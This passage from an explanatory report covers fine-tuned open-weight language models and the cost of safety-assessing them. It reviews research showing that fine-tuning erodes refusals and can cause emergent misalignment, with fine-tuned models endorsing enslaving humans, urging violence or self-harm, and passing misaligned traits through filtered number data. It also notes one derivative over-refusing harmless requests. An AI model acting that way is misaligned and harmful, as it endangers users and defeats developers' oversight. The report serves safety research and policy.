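# Safety assessments for fine-tuned AI models and their effect on open-weight developers and startups

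## What is a fine-tuned derivative, and how is one made?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually on a small dataset, to change what it does well or how it behaves. The resulting model is a derivative of the original. Fine-tuning is often the practical choice for an organisation that wants a language model for a special purpose. Many capable models are free to download, and the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI explains in *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) that there is little reason to build one from scratch.

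Take a clinic that wants software to sort its incoming letters into referrals, test results and complaints. Its one engineer downloads a free model, collects a few thousand letters that staff have already sorted, trains the model on them and installs the result on the clinic's own computer. Real projects look much like this. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models for businesses, fine-tuned a model as a clinical scribe on up to 30,000 examples, each with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

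The upstream developer, which trained the original model, may have tested it at length for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before releasing it. But the clinic, a downstream modifier, now runs a different model. If that model must have its own safety assessment, the clinic has to pay for one, as does every startup and volunteer who fine-tunes a model. Without one, the only test results are for a model the clinic does not use. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) says that modifiers may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they have added, while upstream developers cannot foresee every modification.

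### Weights, training and release

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input. The program takes in text as tokens and uses multiplication and addition to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The model's abilities and tendencies are in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and change it.

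Developers set a model's weights in two main stages. Meta's Llama 3 family is a well-documented example. In pre-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to predict the next token across roughly 15 trillion tokens of text. After this stage, a model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, Meta ran several rounds of training on example instructions and on human preferences between answers, and added its safety mitigations. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.

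Safety training adjusts the same weights as the rest of a model's training, so a downloaded model has no separate safety component that fine-tuning would leave intact. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals, sometimes by accident. Meta released a separate filter model, Llama Guard 3, to screen Llama 3's inputs and outputs, but someone running Llama 3 on their own machine can leave the filter out.

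An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable ones, all of them Chinese, and notes that a developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it. The developer also cannot stop people from fine-tuning it or shut down the derivatives they make. The developer of a closed model can do both, because the weights stay on its servers. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will no longer let its remaining customers create self-serve fine-tuning jobs, and their existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the base models.

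### From examples to a new model

The modifier first chooses a base model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. (Price lists also use "base" more narrowly, for a model that has had only pre-training.) The choice depends on the model's size, licence and language, and on how much post-training it has already had. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers a service called Tinker for fine-tuning open-weight models. Its price list, *Models & Pricing*, recommends starting task-specific work from a "hybrid" model, which can answer with or without written-out reasoning. It recommends raw pre-trained models for research, or for people who want to do all the post-training themselves. Raw pre-trained models have not been through the stage where Meta, for one, adds its safety mitigations.

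The engineer next needs examples. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form, pairs of a context x and a target text y. For the clinic, x is a letter and y is the word "referral" or "complaint". The engineer keeps some pairs out of the training set to test the model later.

Training needs a number for how wrong the model currently is, and this number is the loss. For one pair it is

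L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each correct token y_t, given the letter and the part of the answer that comes before. Suppose the right answer is a single token, "referral", and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11.

To bring the loss down, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

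new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

Most practical methods refine this rule. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The program repeats the cycle on each small batch of examples, and often goes through the whole dataset several times. Each full pass is called an epoch.

During training, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the modifier picks one to keep. The last one is not always the best, since a model can fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Testing on the held-out letters helps catch this, as does trying the model out during the run. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker lets developers send test prompts to a model while it is still being fine-tuned. But these checks cover only the behavior being tested, so an engineer who compares checkpoints by how well they sort letters will not learn how those checkpoints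 respond to a request for a poison.

A modifier can also have a cloud company handle most of the technical work. On Together AI, for example, a user uploads a dataset, starts the fine-tuning job from a web page or command line, and gets back a file they can run anywhere, according to Stanford RCpedia's guide for the university's researchers, *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025).

### Imitation, preference and reward

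The procedure above is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Two other methods use a different signal.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes a common version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), as a simple classification objective. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. Meta used DPO for Llama 3 after finding that a more elaborate reinforcement learning method took more compute on large models and performed worse. Preference training suits qualities such as tone or tact, which are easier to recognise than to describe.

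In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, and a rule scores them. The rule might be a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a second model that predicts human ratings. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because trainers don't have to supply example answers, the model can in principle learn to produce better answers than any they have.

If fine-tuning only refines what the base model already does, tests of the base model should show most of what a derivative could do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a computer can check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move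 was right and 0 otherwise. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These were small models playing a board game, and the team's follow-up on mathematics tested a different question, how pre-training affects later gains. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about inferring a derivative's limits from tests of its base model.

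### Why training on one task can weaken others

The clinic's loss function measures only how well the model labels letters. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a training step that improves letter-sorting can make its French worse, and the loss won't reflect the decline. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

Estimates of how much general capability models lose in fine-tuning vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning improved the trained skills but cut scores for general capabilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Models got worse at following instructions and understanding other languages, and the losses hurt most when a request needed old and new skills together, such as solving a mathematics problem while writing only in lowercase. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting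 in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects earlier studies whose findings include drops of about 2% and about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One of those studies found that some models degraded sharply while others barely changed.

Much of the spread probably comes from training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) compared training runs with similar gains on the new task and found that low learning rates caused little forgetting, while high ones could cause a great deal. But lowering the rate does not always work. When *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) taught models grammatical labelling from scarce data, the lowest rate avoided severe forgetting but also kept the model from learning the task. A task close to what the model already does may need only a low rate, which would reconcile the two results, although neither paper settles the point.

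Modifiers have other ways to limit forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that even short runs on small datasets cause forgetting, but that mixing in general web text greatly reduces it without slowing the new learning. Reinforcement learning also tends to disturb the original model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned a science question-answering task faster with supervised fine-tuning, but kept more of its original internal structure with reinforcement learning. Some researchers have concluded that models memorise under supervised fine-tuning and generalise under reinforcement learning, but *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) disputes this because the comparisons behind that conclusion often used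 short training, uneven data or weak base models.

"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word in some cases. In a study in the *Mapping* collection, Kotha and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task it faces and leaves the old ability in place. If so, an ability that seems lost may return under a different prompt. The base model's scores are weak evidence about a derivative until the assessor knows how the modifier trained it, and the finished weights do not record the learning rate.

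### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to keep several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu and colleagues left the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on, the adapter. For each weight matrix W that the modifier wants to adapt, the model uses

W' = W + BA

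in its place, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has n rows and n columns, B is n × r and A is r × n. The number r is the rank, and it is far smaller than n. Only A and B change in training. B starts out as all zeros, so on the first step the adapted model is identical to the original. Implementations usually multiply BA by a constant as well, to keep the size of the updates steady.

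An adapter has far fewer parameters than the model it modifies. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model has an internal dimension of 4,096, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of parameters in an adapter for one matrix as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8% of the original. For the whole model, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives a count of 0.70 billion adapter parameters at rank 256 with every layer adapted. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 16 would need about 44 million. At two bytes each, the adapter file would be about 90 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

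As a result, fine-tuned versions are very easy to store and share. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 separate full versions of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, would fill about 35 terabytes, whereas one copy with 100 adapters would fill 354 gigabytes. A server can hold the base model in memory and swap adapters as requests come in.

A small adapter file can still change a model substantially. When the program multiplies B by A, it gets a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which can alter all 16.8 million weights in W. The low rank restricts the pattern of the changes but not their size. Changing a model's behaviour also doesn't require storing much information. Thinking Machines estimates that common reinforcement learning methods supply roughly one bit of information per attempt. By that estimate, a run of 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000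 bits, which even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can hold, since it has 3 million parameters.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns the task as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning, provided the modifier adapts all layers and uses a learning rate about ten times higher. Baseten saw a similar result with its clinical scribe, where adapters of rank 8 and above kept pace with full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind. LoRA does worse when the dataset is too big for the adapter's capacity. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on programming and mathematics, with up to about 20 billion tokens of training text, and found that LoRA learned less of the new material but forgot less of what the model could already do. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*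 (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices, even when the resulting models score equally on the task. An assessor therefore has no grounds to assume that results for one carry over to the other.

### How much compute, and at what price

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run performs. A standard estimate is

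training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 comes from counting operations, as in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as many operations, which adds 4. The estimate leaves out a part of the calculation that depends on the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses this factor. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the estimate is 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reported.

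For an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10 million tokens, the formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7, or about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1.5 million times as much. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because the program skips the gradients for the fixed weights. Thinking Machines puts LoRA's compute at slightly more than two-thirds that of full fine-tuning, or around 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP here. The gap between fine-tuning and pre-training matters to lawmakers who use compute as the trigger for new duties, since an ordinary fine-tune takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training.

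Reinforcement learning can be an exception. Generating all those attempts takes extra compute, and developers may run the training for a long time. In the chess experiments, as the compute budget grew, the best allocation for the 20-million-parameter model was between 5% and 32% of all compute for reinforcement learning.

Prices are low too. At the end of November 2026, Together AI listed supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B at $0.34 per million tokens in one table and $0.38 in another. Ten million tokens would cost $3.40 or $3.80 at those rates, but the minimum charge is $4. Tinker charges $0.44 per million tokens to train the similar Qwen3-8B, or $4.40 for 10 million. Each extra pass through the data is billed again. A single pass through a dataset the size of Baseten's largest, about 180 million tokens, would cost $61 to $68 at Together AI's rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. Large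 models cost more. Tinker charges $32 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so 10 million tokens cost $320.

These sums cover only the training run. Together AI bills separately for hosting the finished model, and one hour on a dedicated Nvidia H100 chip costs $5.49, more than the $4 training job. Staff time for collecting and checking examples will often be the largest expense. The $4 training bill is therefore a poor guide to what a modifier can afford, even though almost any assessment would cost far more than that.

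### Other ways to change a model

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to adapt a model. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025) arranges the main ones by depth of customisation, from careful prompting, the shallowest, to distillation, the deepest. The table includes most of these methods and adds merging and quantisation, both common among people who share open-weight models.

| Technique | What the modifier changes | New set of weights? |
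|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions that go in with each request | No |
| Settings such as temperature | How randomly the program picks among likely tokens | No |
| Retrieval | The documents that software looks up and adds to the prompt | No |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Yes |
| LoRA | A small adapter beside the fixed base model | A small added set, or a full new set once the modifier folds it into the base |
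| Merging | The weights of two or more models, combined by averaging or a similar rule | Yes |
| Quantisation | The precision of each weight, for example 4 bits in place of 16 | Yes, a close approximation of the old set |
| Distillation | A second model, which trains on the outputs of the first | Yes, in a separate model |

Merging needs no examples or training. Someone can average the weights of two derivatives of the same base model on an ordinary computer. The formula for training compute gives zero for this, even though the merged model may behave differently from both originals. Quantisation compresses a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. It can shrink an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes to 4, and the person doing it normally hopes that the model's behaviour will stay the same.

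Unlike the other techniques, distillation can produce a model that contains none of the original's weights. Developers can even distill a closed model, using only its answers. They can also combine the techniques. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a paper on predicting defects in 3D printing, used the researchers' own data to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta had trained with the help of outputs from its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The defect predictor is therefore a fine-tune of a partly distilled model.

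A new set of weights is a convenient legal marker because it is usually clear whether one exists, but it is a less reliable guide to whether behaviour has changed. A quantised copy has new weights but may act almost exactly like the original, while a prompt or a connection to outside tools can change what a system does without changing its weights. Williams and colleagues count such changes as downstream development when they are made through scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model. Hacker and Holweg treat every output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model. They would have the developer test the model on general benchmarks and the customiser test it in the setting where people will use it.

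Adapters complicate the question of what to test. An adapter does nothing without its base model, so the two have to be assessed together. But users can also load an adapter onto a derivative made by someone else, and the people who published the two might never have run them together.

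## Does fine-tuning make a model less safe?

A fine-tuned model can be riskier than its base model in three ways. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Someone who has the weights can deliberately remove the safety training, which several research teams have shown to be cheap. Fine-tuning can also give the model a dangerous ability that the base model lacked.

The evidence on whether fine-tuning gives models new dangerous abilities is mostly indirect. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. But some of the methods were better prompts or web-browsing tools, and a higher benchmark score is not dangerous in itself. The worry is about skills that have both harmless and harmful uses. For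 example, a model that a security firm trains to find flaws in its own software can also find flaws in other people's. It is unclear how much an ordinary fine-tune can improve such a skill beyond the base model's level.

Researchers have done far more experiments on accidental loss of safety training. This risk also matters most for startups and volunteers, because a model can lose its safety training even when someone fine-tunes it on harmless data with good intentions.

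### Accidental loss of safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning that fine-tuning can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public datasets that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. Two of the datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of general instructions with answers. The third, LLaVA-Instruct, also includes images and was suitable only for Llama-2.

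To measure safety, the team collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Dataset | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
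| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. The damage was consistently worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Mixing safety examples into the training data only partly reduced it. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples added, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the most harmful kind of answer 22.1% of the time, four times its rate before fine-tuning.

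Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other skills, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to answer any request, so they are a harder test of refusals than the clinic's letters, which teach it to print one of three labels. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, concluded that most fine-tuning tends to remove guardrails, but five combinations of model and dataset are too few to support that conclusion.

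In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, a Canadian government team, repeated the experiment on newer models and with many more runs. They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. Each run lasted five epochs, and the team repeated it with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Across this and a follow-up experiment, they tested 150 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and counted how many requests each checkpoint fulfilled.

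In every combination, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the model they came from. The exact share varied with the seed. For example, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled from 73% to 82% of unsafe requests.

The paper describes both original models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to versions that have had only pre-training. If the team used those versions, there was little safety training to lose, and part of the increase may just reflect a model learning to answer questions at all. The study is therefore weaker evidence of lost safety than its title suggests.

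The follow-up experiment tested whether the damage comes from the training data or from the act of training itself. The team had Llama write its own answers to the same questions, then fine-tuned it on those. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one trained on human-written answers, so unfamiliar content seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. In earlier work that Fraser and colleagues review, Lyu and colleagues found that Llama-2 lost some of its safety even after fine-tuning on primary-school mathematics. A modifier therefore can't establish that a dataset is safe just by checking it for harmful material.

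*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a 2026 study, found the same effect in three models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning on harmless audio raised the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers had filtered the data by proximity to get that result, so the figure describes a bad case, not a typical dataset.

Fine-tuning does not have to lower a model's average safety when the company running it takes precautions. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, the resulting models were safer on average than the original. According to OpenAI's log, the company checked each new model against its usage policies before activating it. The team inferred that the service had also added safeguards, but could not see what they were. However, a version trained on the Dolly dataset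 produced threats and crude insults that the team had not seen from the original. People who fine-tune open weights on their own machines would have to add their own checks and safeguards.

### Derivatives that people actually publish

In all these experiments, researchers chose the datasets. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face, a large model hub. The paper mainly presents a patch that strengthens refusals, but it first measures how these models behave without the patch.

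The tests used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. They covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. A panel of three AI judges labelled the answers by majority vote. The table shows the average change from the official instruction-tuned model, in points on a 100-point scale. A minus sign always means the derivatives did worse.

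| Model family | Models compared | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

On harmful requests, the average fell in two families and rose slightly in the other two. The fall for Llama-3.2-1B is overstated because one of the eight models in that row is Meta's raw pre-trained model, which never had the instruction training that the official version received. Excluding that model reduces the average loss from 4.9 points to 3.1 on harmful requests, and from 4.8 to 0.6 on cyber misuse.

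Some individual models changed much more than the averages. Among the Qwen3-1.7B derivatives, a coding model called Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points on harmful requests, while a model trained for function calling (operating other software) gained 18.5. The function-calling model also lost 29.7 points on harmless requests, so it probably became more likely to refuse requests in general. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a clear improvement.

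Excluding Meta's raw model, six of the 11 derivatives in the two smaller families had scores on harmful requests that changed by about three points or less. One of the six lost only 1.9 points, less than an ordinary coding model in the same family, even though its maker had tried to remove refusals. Either the removal had little effect or the tests barely detected it. The official Llama-3.2-1B model itself scored only 55.8 out of 100 on harmful requests, so its derivatives had less safety to lose than those of a model with a higher score.

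Han and Takahashi warn against reading the averages as rates for all derivatives. They favoured models with good documentation and deliberately included some unsafe ones, and their AI judges often disagreed. The study also does not show what caused each change, because the makers used different data and methods. But it is the best reason to doubt that the large safety losses in the Alpaca and Dolly experiments are typical. Averages can also mislead, because a few ordinary-looking derivatives became much less safe.

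### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals is more willing to help with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which a model trained on a narrow, flawed task gives harmful answers to innocent questions about unrelated topics.

Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The journal version is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained undisclosed security holes. The training data contained nothing about violence or politics, yet on unrelated questions the model sometimes spoke in favour of enslaving humans, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or told users to electrocute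 themselves. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, so the security holes in the training data caused the change.

The best-known figure for how often this happened, about 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

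Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger test of how widespread the effect is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on both insecure and secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, and another AI model scored the completions. One sentence began with the speaker saying they had been betrayed by someone they trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the friendship ended after it was trained on secure code, but after training on insecure code it had the speaker threaten the other person with a gun.

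The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models, the very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three more showed it with one. Bigger models tended to be worse (a correlation of 0.67), though the pattern came mostly from models above 200 billion parameters. If this pattern holds, experiments on small models could understate the risk for large ones.

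Flawed medical advice had a much stronger effect than flawed code. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 did worse on the same test. Some of the test's sentences concern safety and harm, so part of the decline may come from the models repeating what they learned rather than from the behavior spreading to new subjects. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test.

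Modifiers can sometimes avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In the insecure-code runs, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. By stopping at the last safe checkpoint, Schreiber and Goldstein kept 93% of the task performance on average. In five of the seven affected runs, they avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90%. They never managed this with medical advice, because the misalignment appeared too early. Stopping early also requires testing for misalignment during training, not only for task performance.

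Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as early papers implied. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to repair the model and even protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. So a modifier can't rely on brief training on good data to repair a model.

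Rao and colleagues also gave their misaligned model a standard test of harmful requests, and its handling of them had stayed largely the same. The model did give bad answers to innocent questions, so a safety assessor who checks only refusals could pass a model with this problem.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original on 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and abuse. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it, and checked that the models hadn't simply become less competent. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in quite different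 ways, so a single score can hide the kind of harm a user would encounter.

For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. So for a startup with sound data, the ordinary loss of refusals looks like the more relevant danger. Emergent misalignment is mainly a risk for developers whose data is bad in a way they have not noticed, such as old code full of security holes. The team ran each combination only once, so the size of the effect for any one model is uncertain.

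Some bad training data may be impossible to spot. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code. They then had it generate sequences of numbers and filtered out any with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest could become misaligned too, which is a risk for anyone who uses distillation.

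Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread in this way. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a villainous persona latent in the model. The model may infer from the examples that whoever wrote them means harm, and generalise from that. Or the cause may lie in the training process. Each explanation is based on different models and datasets, so nobody has been able to test them properly against one another.

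Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards, which is consistent with the idea that something already in the model matters. If the prediction works well enough, an upstream developer could one day warn modifiers about weak spots. The same team tried several training schedules and found none that gave clearly better behaviour at a similar training loss. This is less encouraging than the results on early stopping, although a model can reach a good task score before its loss stops falling.

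### From test results to real harm

These experiments measure how models answer test prompts, not whether anyone was hurt. Williams and colleagues looked for real cases of harm from downstream modification and found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce". The cases they discuss as plausible involve deepfake images, not text.

The scarcity of cases is weak evidence that derivatives are harmless. Williams and colleagues note that it is hard to show that a modification caused a particular harm, and that journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI system without asking which model it used or whether someone had altered that model. If a fraudster uses a fine-tuned model to write letters, the victim sees only the letters. But people who want to impose a cost on everyone who modifies a model can't count missing evidence in their favor either. For text models, they have laboratory results and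 a plausible account of how harm could follow.

The test results can also overstate harm. One SORRY-Bench prompt asks for insults to use on a relative over politics. A fine-tuned Llama model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and the automatic scorer still counted the request as fulfilled. A fine-tuned Mistral model wrote a list of real insults. Fraser and colleagues use these two replies to argue that assessors should measure how harmful an answer is as well as whether the model refused.

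Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. For example, a persuasive email may have the same text whether a marketer or a phishing scammer sends it, and the model has no information about which one is the sender. The harm in phishing comes from the link or attachment, which the model also has no access to. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in places such as email filters.

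On this view, a safety assessment of every derivative would often test for the wrong risks. Suppose the clinic's model no longer refuses any request, but the clinic's software accepts only "referral", "complaint" or "test result" as output. Nobody can get instructions for a poison out of that system. A wrong label could still delay a patient's referral, and a standard test of harmful requests would not detect that error. Stanford HAI likewise recommends that policymakers concentrate on downstream use, information sharing and risk mitigation.

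But two models in the same setting can pose different risks, and testing the models can reveal the difference. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) the same before and after fine-tuning and changed only the weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers still rose almost sixfold after training on the Alpaca dataset.

The phishing example also depends on a user with bad intentions. With emergent misalignment, a user may ask for advice and get a dangerous answer. An email filter won't help that person. A filter on the model's outputs might, and it would be a defence in the deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But someone who publishes weights for download cannot make anyone who uses them install such a filter.

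The argument is stronger against a uniform assessment that ignores how people will use a derivative than against testing models at all. Hacker and Holweg propose that developers run general tests and customisers test in the intended setting, which would keep testing while taking use into account. Their proposal is hardest to apply to a general chat model that a volunteer uploads for anyone to use, because there is no single setting to test.

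### Does the base model's assessment carry over?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that an evaluation of a base model provides little information about its derivatives. They rely mainly on experiments in which people deliberately removed safety training. Those experiments show what a hostile modifier can do, but most modifiers are not hostile, and the claim is too broad when applied to their models.

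Of a base model's safety test results, those on dangerous abilities probably carry over best to its derivatives. A derivative starts with what its base model knows, and in all four families that Han and Takahashi tested, the average derivative was worse than its base model at general knowledge and reasoning. If the base model was far from being able to help with a biological weapon, a short fine-tune on letters or recipes is unlikely to change that. The inference is weaker if the modifier trained the model on biology or hacking, used a lot of reinforcement learning, or started from a model that was already close to a dangerous level. Tests of the base model can also miss an ability that it has but rarely shows.

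Results on refusals carry over much less reliably. Many derivatives stay close to the original, but some lose much of its tendency to refuse, and nobody has found a dependable way to tell them apart without testing. A derivative's stated purpose is a poor guide. Han and Takahashi also measured how far each derivative's weights and its internal representation of refusal had drifted from the original, and neither measure reliably identified the models that had become worse. Assessors still need the base model's scores to tell whether fine-tuning caused a problem or the model had it all along.

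Refusal scores also don't measure emergent misalignment. To check for it, a modifier has to ask the new model innocent questions on subjects unrelated to the training data and look for harmful answers. The modifier can take the questions from the base model's assessment but has to run them on the new model. How much of this testing is needed depends on how the model will be used. For the clinic's letter-sorter, checking that the software rejects anything except the three labels may be more useful than testing the model with hundreds of harmful prompts. For a chat model open to the public, a modifier who has not rerun the refusal tests does not know whether the base model's results still hold.

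## What does a fresh safety assessment involve, and what does it cost?

A safety assessment can be an automatic check that takes 15 minutes or a research programme that takes a year or more. Both test a model for harmful behaviour and end in a judgement on whether it may be released or used. A startup can't work out the cost of a duty to assess every derivative until it knows which tests are required.

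### The steps of an assessment

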